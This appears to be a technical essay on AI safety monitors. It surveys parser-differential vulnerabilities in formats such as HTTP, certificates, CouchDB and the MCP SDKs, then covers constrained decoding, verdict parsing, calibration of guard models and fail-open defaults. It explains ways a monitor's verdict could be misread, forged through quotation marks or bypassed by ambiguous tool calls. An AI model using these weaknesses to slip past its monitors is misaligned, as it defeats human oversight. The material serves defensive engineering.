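A clearer specification might have prevented the faults with Android packages and email addresses. The ZIP format, which Android packages follow, allows two files to have the same name but doesn't specify which one counts, and someone writing an email parser has to combine three specifications. Programmers introduced most of the other faults when designing or writing software for formats whose rules were clear enough. The malformed comment in iOS, for instance, was not valid XML, but several parsers accepted it.

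Android's two parsers seem to have differed by accident. Both stored the files in a lookup table, but when two files had the same name, one kind of table kept the last one added and the other returned the first, so Android could check the signature on one file and install the other.

In the case with a human reader, an attacker gave an embedded file a name that, inside the viewer's prompt, read like the viewer's own statement that the file was safe. An auditor could likewise mistake judged text for the monitor's own words if the monitor quoted it in a free-text reason.

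Ali and Smith picked cases whose cause they could establish from public information, and they limited the number in each pattern, so their survey can't show how common each pattern is. They also found differentials hard to detect, because real programs rarely build a neat parse tree that a tester could compare with another program's. One "parser" they found only searched its input for keywords. Fuzzing, which feeds programs large numbers of generated inputs, has uncovered many differentials but can't show that none remain. In *Applications of Language-Theoretic Security Towards System Security* (2025), Ali went on to develop a new fuzzing method for finding them.

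### Correcting each reader separately

When a browser opens a secure website, it checks the site's certificate. In the certificate, a company called a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. To get one, the site's owner writes a request. The authority reads the site's name from the request, checks that the applicant controls the site, and signs the certificate. Browsers later read the name from the certificate.

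In *PKI Layer Cake*, Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson (2009) showed that certificate authorities and browsers could find different names in the same certificate. A certificate could contain several names. The OpenSSL library, as programmers commonly used it, returned only the first, Internet Explorer accepted all of them, and Firefox accepted only the last. Someone who controlled one site could therefore obtain a certificate that browsers accepted for another, such as a bank's. The authority's signature was genuine but did not ensure that programs read the certificate the same way.

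No single party could fix this, because each could correct its own parser but the disagreement would end only if they all adopted the same rule. Kaminsky and colleagues described the problem as "smeared across" browser makers, authorities and the maintainers of cryptographic libraries. For the repeated names, they wanted the libraries to change, and thought the other two groups might need to settle on a policy and measure their exposure. For a newer field designed to hold several names, Kaminsky and colleagues could only "expect or at least hope" that every parser would accept the whole list.

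A program that reads a parser's printed output can misread the data even when the parser is correct. According to Ali and Smith, the same research also found that OpenSSL treated two field identifiers as different internally but printed them identically, so a program that parsed the printed text could confuse them. An audit tool has the same weakness if it reads a text rendering of a verdict instead of the verdict itself.

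### Making one reader copy the other

CouchDB is a database that stores JSON documents, including one for each user account that lists the user's roles. Ordinary users must not assign roles to themselves. In 2017 the project disclosed that two of its components read a repeated `roles` field differently. The JavaScript code that checked a new account used the last list, while the code written in Erlang that later decided what the user could do used the first. A new user could put the administrator role in the first list, pass the check with the last, and become an administrator. Together with a second flaw, this let an anonymous user run commands on the server.

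The developers changed the Erlang code to take the last value, as the JavaScript code did. According to CouchDB's *CVE-2017-12635* (2017), the flaw had affected every earlier version of the database.

This made the two components read the same list, but CouchDB still accepted documents with two lists. A proxy that kept the first list could still read a document differently from the database behind it. If CouchDB had rejected such documents, no later program would have received one.

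The fix also changed the meaning of old data. If a stored account had two lists of roles, the upgraded software would read a different list from the one it had been enforcing. Anyone who changes a verdict parser has the same problem with old logs, because the new parser may read "block" in a verdict that the old one read as "allow". The log should record the original text, the decision the program enforced, and the parser version it used.

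### Tightening the standard

Web servers provide the longest record of how programs read a shared format. A large website usually has a front-end server that receives visitors' requests and passes them to a back-end server over a shared connection. In HTTP/1.1, an old but still common version of the web's protocol, nothing marks the boundary between two requests, so each server has to work out where one ends. The sender can give the content's length in bytes in a Content-Length header, or use a Transfer-Encoding header and send the content in chunks, each preceded by its size.

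If a request has both headers and the two servers rely on different ones, they place its end at different points. The back end may then treat the leftover bytes as the start of the next visitor's request, and an attacker who chose those bytes can often take over the site. Engineers call this request smuggling. Kettle (2019), in *HTTP Desync Attacks*, credits the company Watchfire with first documenting it in 2005.

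The specification said that Transfer-Encoding overrides Content-Length. Yet in July 2021 Nottingham, an editor of a new edition, told server developers that researchers had found smuggling possible in one deployment "even if the specification's requirements are followed closely". The draft warned that a request with both headers "ought to be handled as an error". He asked whether to strengthen "ought" to SHOULD or MUST, since the researchers had found a number of servers that didn't reject such requests.

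The new edition, *HTTP/1.1* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), came out the following June and kept the word "ought". *clte pipeline* quotes rules from it that let a server either reject the request or go by Transfer-Encoding alone, but require it to close the connection after responding. Closing the connection discards any leftover bytes, which limits the damage even if the two servers disagree. But a server can follow this rule only if it recognises that both headers are present.

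The developers of nginx, a widely used web server, had already gone further. Dounin (2021), in *Disabled requests with both Content-Length and Transfer-Encoding*, acknowledged that the specification strictly defined how to handle these requests, but wrote that "the most secure approach seems to reject them". He did not expect legitimate clients to send any. His reasoning also applies to a verdict that states two outcomes. An operator could define which one counts, but that rule would work only if every program followed it. If the first program to receive the verdict rejects it, the others never have to interpret it.

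Some choices remain open even in the 2022 edition. Each header line should end with a particular pair of characters, but a recipient may accept the second one alone. If the first appears alone, the recipient may treat that part of the message as invalid or replace the character with a space. In *HTTP/1.1 must die*, Kettle reports finding a server that did not accept a shortened ending where the headers stop. This was harmless by itself, but an attacker could have exploited it if the server sat behind a front end that did accept one. The server's strictness would have made the combination less safe, although neither program would have broken the rule.

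Kettle argues more broadly that six years of fixes made the problem look solved. Many firewalls now block the requests that testers use to detect smuggling, so a scan may find nothing on a site that is still vulnerable. In several of his newer cases, one server recognised a slightly malformed header that the other ignored. Cloudflare relays traffic for other companies' websites, and a disagreement inside its network exposed more than 24 million sites until it fixed the problem, within hours of the report. Amazon knew of a disagreement between its load balancer and Microsoft's web server but left the default settings alone because it didn't want to break very old clients, so customers have to switch on the stricter settings themselves.

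### Changing the format

HTTP/2, a later version of the protocol, is binary and has one built-in way to give a message's length. *The Desync Endgame Begins*, a page from PortSwigger, the security company where Kettle works, calls smuggling "virtually impossible" with HTTP/2. This is the strongest evidence in the record for designing an unambiguous format instead of fixing parsers one at a time.

The benefit is lost when a front end accepts HTTP/2 from visitors but translates each request into HTTP/1.1 for the back end, as many do. Kettle considers this even more dangerous than using HTTP/1.1 throughout, because the translation introduces another value for the message's length that can conflict with the others.

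A company could repeat this mistake with a monitor. It might design an unambiguous one-word verdict for the enforcing program, then have a gateway turn each verdict into a large JSON event for its audit system. The enforcing program would be safe from ambiguity, but the audit tools could still read the same event differently. To prevent this, the company would have to pass the short verdict unchanged to every program that relies on it.

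### Rewriting the message on the way

A canonical form can also fail if each program has its own. In the F5 case, a proxy filtered requests before forwarding them to the server behind it. Both programs converted web addresses to a canonical form, as good practice recommends, but the server deleted part of an address that the proxy kept. A request that the proxy allowed could therefore lead the server to a protected file. The two addresses would have matched if the server had used the proxy's result without converting it again.

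Zoom's chat server worked more like the gateway that rewrites verdicts, because it parsed each message and wrote a new one for the recipient. But it copied certain invalid bytes into the new message unchanged. One of the two XML parsers counted those bytes as one character and the other counted them as three, so a sender could write text that the server parsed as one message and the recipient's program parsed as two. The fix added a missing check that the characters were valid.

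In a monitor's output, strange characters are most likely to pass through a gateway in a reason that quotes the judged material. A gateway that rebuilds the JSON but copies the reason byte for byte would have Zoom's problem. It should check the encoding of every string before writing it out, or leave the reason out of the message that the enforcing program reads.

### Rejecting ambiguous input

JSON parsers disagree so often that they seem unlikely ever to agree on every irregular input. Miller's survey found that parsers treat repeated names differently, and Kivalo and Ginzboorg found exploitable discrepancies in most of the pairs they tested. According to *Large Language Models Based JSON Parser Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (Zhong, Cao and Zhang, 2024), an earlier study by Harrand and colleagues tested Java's JSON libraries on 206 valid files and 267 malformed ones. The libraries varied widely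 in how they handled the malformed files and unusual cases such as large numbers and duplicates.

Zhong and colleagues outline a tool for finding bugs in such libraries. They expect most disagreements between libraries to come from deliberate features, such as dropping empty fields, and plan to filter those disagreements out. A team comparing two verdict parsers should keep them, because a deliberate difference can reverse a decision as easily as a bug can.

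The Go programming language's newer JSON package rejects repeated names by default, returns an error for text that isn't valid UTF-8, and matches field names exactly, including capital letters. hxzhouh, in *encoding/json/v2 Waited Five and a Half Years to Become Go's Default*, traces the package to a developer's personal experiment in February 2021. The Go project accepted it in May 2026. New features could have gone into the old package, but stricter defaults there would have broken programs that relied on its loose ones.

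For that reason the old package remains, and according to Go's migration guide it "will never go away". Programmers who use the new package can also restore the old behaviour one option at a time. An auditor who sees that a program uses the new package therefore needs to check its settings before concluding that it rejects repeated names.

The old package now runs on the new package's code, with settings that preserve its former behaviour. hxzhouh compared 13 behaviours before and after the change and found 12 identical. The exception was how the package writes the character that replaces invalid text. A JSON parser reads both forms as the same string, but their bytes differ, so a signature computed over one would not match the other. This affects systems that rewrite a verdict as JSON before checking its signature, and is another reason to keep the signed bytes.

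Go's developers also offer a library, jsonsplit, for switching cautiously. It can run both packages on a live service's data, keep using the old result and report every difference. This roughly doubles the work, so a busy service can check only a random sample. A team replacing its verdict parser could likewise run the new parser alongside the old one for a few weeks. It could then examine every verdict on which they disagree before letting the new parser approve commands.

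Ali and Smith point out that rejection ends the disagreement only if every program rejects the same verdicts. If the enforcing program rejects a verdict with two outcomes but the audit tool accepts it, the command may be blocked while the log shows an approval. That would confuse an auditor but probably harm nobody. The reverse is worse, because a tolerant enforcing program could run a command based on a verdict that a strict audit tool then discards, leaving a gap in the log. A team that can make only one of the programs strict should choose the enforcing program.

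### Replacing the parser

The case closest to an AI monitor dates from 2026. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for messages between AI applications and outside tools. A company can put a proxy between an application and its tools to inspect the messages and block forbidden ones. Programmers usually build on the protocol with a software development kit (SDK), a ready-made library, and several programming languages each have their own.

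In February, GitHub Advisory Database's *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (2026) warned that the Go SDK ignored capitalisation when matching field names, because it relied on Go's older JSON package. A proxy that looked for the exact names might therefore have missed a message that the SDK then processed. The TypeScript and Python SDKs would have rejected the same message. The maintainers replaced the JSON parser in version 1.3.1.

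A second advisory, GitHub Advisory Database's *Improper handling of null Unicode character* (2026), followed three weeks later. The replacement parser distinguished capital letters correctly but treated another kind of altered name as the original. If a message contained both versions of a field, the later value replaced the earlier one, so the SDK could act on a value that a proxy had not recognised as belonging to that field. Francesco Lacerenza of the security firm Doyensec had reported both flaws, and the maintainers fixed the second in version 1.4.1. Both advisories describe what an attacker could have done and mention no actual attack.

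The episode shows that programs can all reject repeated names and still disagree, if they have different tests for whether two names are the same. A proxy that compares names exactly treats a field name and an altered copy of it as two different names, so it finds no duplicate to reject. A verdict reader should therefore also reject any field name it doesn't expect. A reader that compares the entire verdict with a table of valid strings does this automatically.

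It also shows the limits of testing a fix only against the reported fault. The new parser would have passed a test for capital letters, but comparing it with the TypeScript and Python SDKs on many kinds of malformed names might have revealed the second flaw before release.

### How far the comparison holds

Strict rules are easier to enforce for verdicts than for HTTP. Kettle counts thousands of HTTP/1.1 implementations, and nobody can update them all at once. A company that runs a monitor often chooses the verdict format, writes the prompt and maintains the code that reads the reply. It can therefore reject every irregular verdict without having to worry about customers with very old software, as Amazon had to.

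But owning both readers has not always been enough. CouchDB's two readers were parts of one database, and GitLab configured both its proxy and its server. *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2021) reports that Apple's iOS used at least four XML parsers. Three of them handled malformed comments differently, and an app could exploit this to give itself permissions that Apple had not granted. These organisations could have changed either reader, but they apparently didn't know that the readers disagreed.

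Ali and colleagues recommend the usual LangSec remedy of building every parser from one shared grammar. As far as they know, few developers have adopted the tools for it. For a short verdict, a shared table of valid strings would serve the same purpose with much less effort.

Ownership also helps less as a system grows. A gateway, a vendor's SDK, a log collector and a search tool may each parse the verdict, and the company may have written none of them. An ordinary upgrade can introduce a new parser, as it did for users of the Go SDK. Before relying on a format, a team would need a list of every program that parses the verdict, including those that only copy it.

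None of these surveys and advisories describes an incident in which software misread a live monitor's verdict. Researchers have caught such mistakes in evaluations, including the parser that found CORRECT inside INCORRECT. The lack of reported incidents is only weak evidence that live systems don't make these mistakes. Ali and Smith's survey dates from 2023 and covers only faults with a publicly documented cause. A company that found such a fault in its private code would also have little reason to announce it, because outsiders would have nothing to update.

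In the certificate, HTTP and CouchDB cases, the attacker wrote the ambiguous message directly and could try as many variations as necessary. An outsider can influence a verdict only through the monitor that writes it, so these older cases probably overstate the danger to verdicts, unless a component that handles the verdicts later is hostile or faulty.

They apply more directly to the tool calls that a monitor judges. The agent writes the tool call, possibly under the influence of a web page it has read, and the monitor inspects it much as a certificate authority inspects a request. The flaws in the Go SDK were of this kind because they concerned the messages a proxy inspects, not the proxy's decisions. A team with time to remove only one disagreement should probably start by parsing each tool call once and sharing the result.

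## Whether the model can be held to the grammar

Constrained decoding can stop a model from writing a badly formatted verdict, whereas a strict parser can only reject one after it is written. At each step, the software blocks every token that would break the format. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer this feature, and it largely removes the formatting errors that make tolerant parsing attractive. However, it can also make an uncertain monitor produce a verdict that looks like any other.

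### One token at a time

Suppose the only permitted verdicts are `{"outcome":"allow"}` and `{"outcome":"block"}`. The software works as follows.

1. Before the model writes anything, the software compiles the schema into an automaton, a machine whose state records how much of a valid verdict the model has written.
2. After each token, it moves the automaton to the matching state.
3. It works out which tokens could come next in a valid verdict. After `{"outcome":"`, for example, the model may write "allow" or "block", or a fragment such as "al", but not "perhaps".
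4. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. Programmers call this masking.
5. It divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks a token from them.

It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the verdict is complete. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and Z is the total probability of all the permitted tokens, the new probability of a permitted token is

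p(t) / Z.

A finite automaton is enough for a flat verdict like this one. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains that the company compiles schemas into context-free grammars instead, because objects nested to any depth need a stack. It also reports that a model trained to follow complicated schemas did so 93% of the time on OpenAI's test, and that masking raised this to 100%.

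### A tidy answer from an uncertain model

Now suppose that a monitor must answer "safe" or "unsafe", that each label is a single token, and that the model's probabilities for its first token are these:

| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| safe | 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.60 |
| unsafe | 0.02 | 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.40 |
| anything else | 0.95 | 0 |

If the software picks at random according to these probabilities, it gets "safe" six times in ten. If it always takes the most likely token, it gets "safe" every time. The parser receives the same four letters that it would get if the model had given "safe" a probability of 99%.

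The missing 0.95 may be harmless, since the model may have been about to write "The", as the start of an explanation, or "Safe" with a capital letter. But it may also have been about to refuse, or to say that it could not tell. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that masking heavily reshapes the model's distribution when the permitted tokens had little probability before masking. A team that runs its own monitor can record Z with each verdict and investigate the verdicts where Z is very small.

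Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking cannot lower the chance of a correct answer if the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format stay the same and the grammar permits that answer. Masking divides the probability of the correct answer by Z at each step, and Z is never more than 1, so this never lowers the probability.

But masking also raises the probability of wrong answers, and the proof counts an unreadable reply as wrong. For a monitor, an unreadable reply and a wrong verdict can have very different consequences. Suppose the command in the example is dangerous and the system blocks whenever it cannot read a verdict. Without the mask, the monitor clears the command 3% of the time. With random sampling from the masked probabilities, it clears the command 60% of the time, even though its accuracy by the proof's measure rises from 2% to 40%.

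These numbers are extreme, and a monitor that wrote unreadable replies 95% of the time would be useless. But a monitor whose replies are normally readable could have probabilities like these on a few strange inputs, and those inputs may be the ones that most need a second look.

### Labels made of several tokens

In the example above, masking at least preserved the ratio between the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". It may change that ratio when a label takes more than one token, because masking removes tokens that can't lead to a valid verdict but doesn't account for how likely the model is to finish a verdict it has started.

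Suppose the model starts with "safe" half the time and "un" half the time. After "un", it continues with "clear" 90% of the time and "safe" 10% of the time. Without constraints, it would write "safe" in 50% of replies, "unclear" in 45% and "unsafe" in 5%. If the software discarded each "unclear" and tried again, about 91% of the verdicts would be "safe" and 9% "unsafe". If it masks instead, "un" can only lead to "unsafe", so every reply that would have been "unclear" becomes "unsafe", and half the verdicts are "unsafe". With other labels, masking could turn uncertain verdicts into approvals.

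*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes three binary digits at random and the grammar requires exactly one 1. The strings 001, 010 and 100 should be equally likely, but masking produces 100 half the time, because the model starts with 1 half the time and must then finish with 00. In another example, from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a string's probability rises from 1/17 to 1/2.

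A perfect correction would weight each token by the chance that the model goes on to finish a valid string, as *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes that nobody can compute that chance exactly for a rich language, since it depends on every possible continuation. For a verdict with two labels, the software can easily calculate the probability of each complete label and compare the two. A team could also choose labels that are single tokens, or add an "unclear" label.

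### What Anthropic and OpenAI guarantee

Anthropic and OpenAI both promise output that matches the developer's schema, but each supports only part of JSON Schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* and OpenAI's current guide differ on several features that a verdict might use.

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A choice from a fixed list | Supported, but capital letters may vary | Supported |
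| Minimum and maximum for a score | Not supported | Supported, except in fine-tuned models |
| Length limits on a list | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 | Minimum and maximum, except in fine-tuned models |
| Objects nested to any depth | Not supported | Supported |
| Optional fields | Up to 24 per request | None, but a field may be null |
| Fields outside the schema | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A developer who uses an unsupported feature gets an error instead of a silently weaker guarantee. Developers can often work around the missing feature. For example, Anthropic doesn't enforce a range of 0 to 100, but it lets a developer list the permitted numbers.

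Both companies make an exception for refusals. This matters a lot for monitors, which read material that models tend to refuse. Anthropic returns a refusal with the status code for a successful request, and the text may not match the schema. OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate field. In either case, the enforcing program has to check why the model stopped before it parses anything. Anthropic also warns that a field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may cause a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

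The second exception is truncation, because the mask guarantees a valid verdict only if the model finishes writing it. Both companies report truncation in the stop reason or status. Constrained decoding can also cause truncation. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* reports that models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly under a grammar, and that small models do so more often.

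Anthropic's third exception is that the model may change the capitalisation of a value from a fixed list. This is easier to miss because the response completes with no error. Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when they compare such values. If only one of two programs follows this advice, they will read the same verdict differently. The change typically affects a word that follows a space, so one-word labels are less likely to be affected. A true-or-false field avoids the problem.

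The guarantees also don't cover what the fields contain. OpenAI warns in its guide that the model always tries to fit the schema and may invent values when the input has nothing to do with it. It suggests telling the model what to return in that case. A monitor could have a label such as "cannot_judge", which would let the model give an answer that the mask would otherwise block.

The mask also does not prevent forgery through an unescaped quotation mark in the monitor's reason, because ending the reason there is valid JSON. The model must then write the next field, and the text it was copying may still influence what it writes.

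Finally, compiling a new schema takes time. OpenAI said in 2024 that typical schemas took under 10 seconds on the first request and complex ones up to a minute. Anthropic stops compiling after 180 seconds, and keeps a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use. A monitor that runs rarely could therefore be slow on each day's first command, and a program that waits only a few seconds for its verdict would get none. Sending a test request beforehand should prevent this.

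### Faults in the service

Providers can fail to deliver the schema-matching output they guarantee. OpenAI's incident notice *Invalid Structured Outputs with gpt-4o and gpt-4o-2024-08-06 models* (2024) reports that some customers who had requested structured outputs received JSON that did not match their schemas. The incident lasted nearly 50 hours, from 10 p.m. on 10 December to 11:45 p.m. on 12 December, Pacific time. The notice gives neither the cause nor the number of customers affected.

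A less certain case comes from *Structured output*, a user's report on OpenAI's developer forum. The user received a GPT-5.4 response, dated 23 May 2026, that contained the same JSON text twice, separated by a line break. The stop reason was "stop", which normally means the model finished as intended. The user had seen this only with GPT-5 models and had written code to work around it. A reply did not identify a cause, so the cause could be the model, OpenAI's software or something specific to that user's requests.

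A strict parser would reject the doubled reply because of the extra text. A tolerant one might take the first or last object, which makes no difference as long as the two are identical. Both cases are good reasons to check every verdict on arrival, even when the provider has promised it will be valid. The check takes almost no computation, and a program that skipped it in December 2024 would have had no protection for two days.

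### Valid verdicts that change on a rerun

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, September 2026) shows which problems an enforced schema fixes and which it does not. In the study, language models judged which of two answers to a prompt was better. In a pilot with 80 prompts, the judges wrote A, B or "tie" in free text. About 24% of replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to parse, compared with almost none from Claude Haiku 4.5.

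Ayyagari traced the failures to truncation. Gemini's replies sometimes hit the 4,096-token limit before reaching the verdict, which came at the end. Explanations on this task normally take a few hundred tokens, so he attributes the long ones to the model repeating itself. He had given Gemini the smallest possible thinking budget, 128 tokens, and expects a normal budget to prevent most of the failures. The 24% is therefore a poor guide to Gemini's performance with ordinary settings.

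For the main study, Ayyagari had Gemini fill in a schema with an explanation followed by a verdict, and had the Claude judges submit the same two fields through a tool. Gemini's parse failures almost disappeared. Across all the judges and benchmarks, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid. It isn't clear why the schema helped so much, because a model can repeat itself inside a JSON string and still run out of tokens. Ayyagari suggests the schema may also have steered Gemini away from the repetition.

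He also set the experiment to stop if more than 1% of the verdicts in the first rerun, or more than 0.5% in a later one, failed to parse. A company could set a similar alarm on a live monitor, since a sudden rise in unreadable verdicts may mean that a provider has changed something or that someone is trying to provoke failures.

The valid verdicts still varied between runs. Each judge evaluated every comparison ten times, with the same input and the temperature at zero, which should make a model choose its most likely token every time. The table shows how often two runs disagreed.

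| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Most verdicts never changed between runs. Gemini's changed on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and two runs disagreed about 40% of the time on those comparisons. Ayyagari suspects the cause is tiny differences in how cloud hardware rounds and groups calculations, which could change a close verdict, but he did not test this. He also did not turn off caching, which can return a stored answer instead of a new one, so the true rates may be higher and Haiku's lead may be partly an artefact of caching.

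Much of this noise cancels out in a ranking of models, and no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it. A monitor's errors don't cancel in the same way, because each verdict decides whether one command runs. Choosing the better of two answers may produce more close calls than judging whether a command is dangerous, so these percentages may not apply to monitors. Still, if an agent submits the same borderline command twice, the monitor could block it once and allow it once, with both verdicts in a valid format.

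### Forcing a verdict to finish

A model held to a grammar can still leave an object unfinished if it reaches the token limit. *TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) describes a mask meant to prevent this. At each step, the mask estimates the smallest number of tokens needed to complete the object and blocks any token that would leave too few. As the limit approaches, the model has to close its strings and brackets.

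The TruncProof paper tested the tool on 100 tasks that asked a model to turn a description into JSON, with a length limit 10% above that of the reference answer. This limit is harsh because models often waste tokens on spaces and line breaks. The grammar covered JSON in general, not each task's schema. The table compares TruncProof with Outlines, the most successful of the other tools tested, with the model always choosing the most likely permitted token.

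| Model and tool | Valid JSON | Identical to the reference | Valid but different |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma2-2B, Outlines | 36 | 22 | 14 |
| Gemma2-2B, TruncProof | 100 | 21 | 79 |
| Llama2-7B, Outlines | 18 | 4 | 14 |
| Llama2-7B, TruncProof | 100 | 2 | 98 |

TruncProof made every object valid without making more of them correct. Some of the objects counted as incorrect may differ only trivially from the reference. But as *The Constraint Tax* also found with enforced schemas, fewer of the bad objects fail to parse, so a program can discard fewer of them.

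The results improved when the software explored many possible continuations before choosing each token. The most thorough search raised the number of exact matches to 58 for Gemma and 41 for Llama, but made generation 11 to 20 times slower. Both models are small and old, and a current one would probably do better.

TruncProof could make a monitor give a verdict before it has finished assessing the evidence. Suppose the monitor writes its reason first and its outcome last, and is running out of tokens when it has written "The command deletes a folder, which the user". With an ordinary mask, the verdict would break off there and the stop reason would be "length". TruncProof would make the model end the sentence and choose an outcome, and the enforcing program would receive a complete verdict.

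Forcing completion can hide an unfinished judgement, but a team that controls the mask can prevent this. When the limit begins to restrict the model's choices, the software could permit only one outcome, such as "unfinished", and record that the limit intervened. Kato and Tarashima found that the model assigned a much lower probability to text forced to end early than to the reference answer, so an unusually improbable verdict may be a sign of forced completion. A simpler precaution is to limit the reasoning and the verdict separately, though this only helps if the software also records when the reasoning hits its limit.

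### Reading the probabilities instead

A program doesn't have to wait for the model to choose a label. If it can see the model's probabilities, it can calculate a score directly:

p(unsafe) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe))

In the earlier example this gives 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.40. A company that blocks anything above 0.30 would block the command, even though "safe" was the more likely label. The program has no text to misread, and the score distinguishes a close decision from an easy one. The score does not show that the two labels had a combined probability of only 0.05, so the program should record that total as well.

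This score is calculated, whereas a "40" that the monitor writes in its reply is text like any other, and the model may have little basis for it. But a calculated score is useful only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that about 40% of messages scored 0.40 are unsafe, for example. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured the average gap between the score and the actual share of unsafe messages across seven benchmarks. The gap was 9.5 percentage points for Llama Guard 3 8B, 12.7 for Llama Guard 4 12B, 11.9 to 19.8 for three sizes of ShieldGemma, and 25.8 for Granite Guardian 3.0 2B. The paper's own guard model had the smallest gap, at 8.75 points, only slightly below Llama Guard 3's.

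The same paper also reports log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Lower is better, and a guard that answered 50% to everything would score about 69. Llama Guard 4 scored 169. It did much better than the constant 50% guess on the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes less. This suggests that most of its probabilities were reasonable but a few were almost certain and wrong, and a high threshold would not catch those.

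*ProbGuard* (2026) argues that a single label can't express how risky a reply is while a model is still writing it. Its method uses the probabilities of the model being judged, not those of a separate monitor, to estimate the chance that the finished reply will be unsafe. Using only the first ten steps, it cut average calibration error by 72% compared with the best alternative. A company that buys the judged model from someone else may not have access to these probabilities.

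As with a written score, the decision depends partly on the threshold, so a single program should apply the threshold and pass on both the score and the result. If a monitor reasons before it answers, its final probabilities also depend on the particular reasoning it wrote, so a score near 1 may mean only that the label agrees with that reasoning.

### What the format costs in accuracy

Evidence from 2026 suggests that a model can reason less well when it has to write in a strict format, as many developers believe, but that the mask is often not the main cause.

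In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of asking for a format in the prompt separately from the effect of enforcing it with a mask, two steps that usually go together. They gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. For the six models with public weights, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models, all fairly recent, lost little or nothing when asked for a format, and also did well with enforced JSON.

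One of those three, GPT-5.4-nano, failed badly with other formats. When the software enforced XML, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which were valid but contained no answer. Its predecessor didn't have this problem, and Lee and colleagues think OpenAI trained the newer model mainly on JSON. An unusual format may work worse than plain JSON, so a team that designs its own verdict grammar should test it on the exact model it plans to use.

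Nguyen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about masking. With the same prompt and format, their eleven models generally did at least as well with it as without it. The two studies disagree partly because they score answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if they could not extract it, so masking raised scores by making answers readable. Lee and colleagues searched malformed replies for an answer, so masking had less room to raise scores. Which comparison is more relevant to a company depends on what it would otherwise do with a malformed verdict.

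The largest gains Nguyen and colleagues found, up to 17.4 points, came from restricting the answer itself. In one task the model had to join the last letters of four names, and the mask allowed only answers with exactly four letters. A list of permitted verdicts also restricts the answer, but it helps the model less because it accepts "allow" whether or not that verdict is correct.

Enforcing a format can lower accuracy more than asking for it does. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's accuracy was first measured at only 27.2%, but that low figure was caused by the model's thinking being cut short rather than by the schema.

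Much of the loss seems to occur when the format leaves no room to reason. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on hard mathematics problems. Requiring valid JSON without a schema made little difference. But when the model had to answer through a function call, it wrote only the arguments, without reasoning first, and its accuracy fell to 10%.

The order of the fields can have a similar effect. Both Anthropic and OpenAI produce fields in the order of the schema, but Anthropic puts required fields before optional ones. If a developer lists an optional reason first and a required outcome second, the monitor will write the outcome before the reason. Making both fields required restores the intended order.

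The most reliable remedy in Lee and colleagues' tests was to let the model answer freely and then have it put the answer into the required format in a second step. This significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two, but it required a second request and about twice as many tokens. Nguyen and colleagues describe a version that added fewer than 15 tokens, in which the model reasons freely and the software switches on the grammar when the model is ready to stop. Anthropic's service is similar when the model's thinking is on, because the grammar applies only to the final reply.

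None of these studies tested safety verdicts, and a monitor may need less reasoning to recognise a dangerous command than to solve a competition problem. A team can measure the effect on its own monitor by running the same labelled commands with and without the mask and counting wrong approvals separately from unreadable replies.

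## What should happen when no verdict can be read

A program that rejects an irregular verdict still has to handle the action the monitor was judging. If it lets the action proceed, a strict parser can make the system less safe, because a "block" with a missing bracket becomes permission. If it blocks the action, strict parsing prevents some of the work users wanted done. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), a post on the engineer's blog tianpan.co, says people often make this choice by accident.

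The program can block the action, let it pass, ask the monitor again, ask a second monitor, or refer the question to a person. The last three may not produce a readable verdict either, since both monitors may fail and the person may be unavailable. Every system therefore needs a final default, either to block the action (fail closed) or to let it pass (fail open).

### What the published defaults cover

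A check can fail because the monitor never runs, for example when the network is down or a developer has mistyped the model's name. It can also fail because the monitor runs but returns something the parser can't read. A default for one of these failures may not apply to the other.

The published defaults vary widely across OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library, Mend's *Error handling*, Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing*, LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Mozilla.ai's *Nemotron Content Safety*, and documentation from TrueFoundry, Penserai, NVIDIA and Anthropic.

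| Software | Failure the documentation describes | Default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Guardrails | A check fails to execute | Pass |
| Mend | A check fails to execute | Pass |
| TrueFoundry, older documentation | A timeout, server error or network fault | Pass |
| Mistral | The moderation service fails | Block if the developer has set `block_on_error` |
| LiteLLM | The call fails, or the verdict doesn't parse | Pass |
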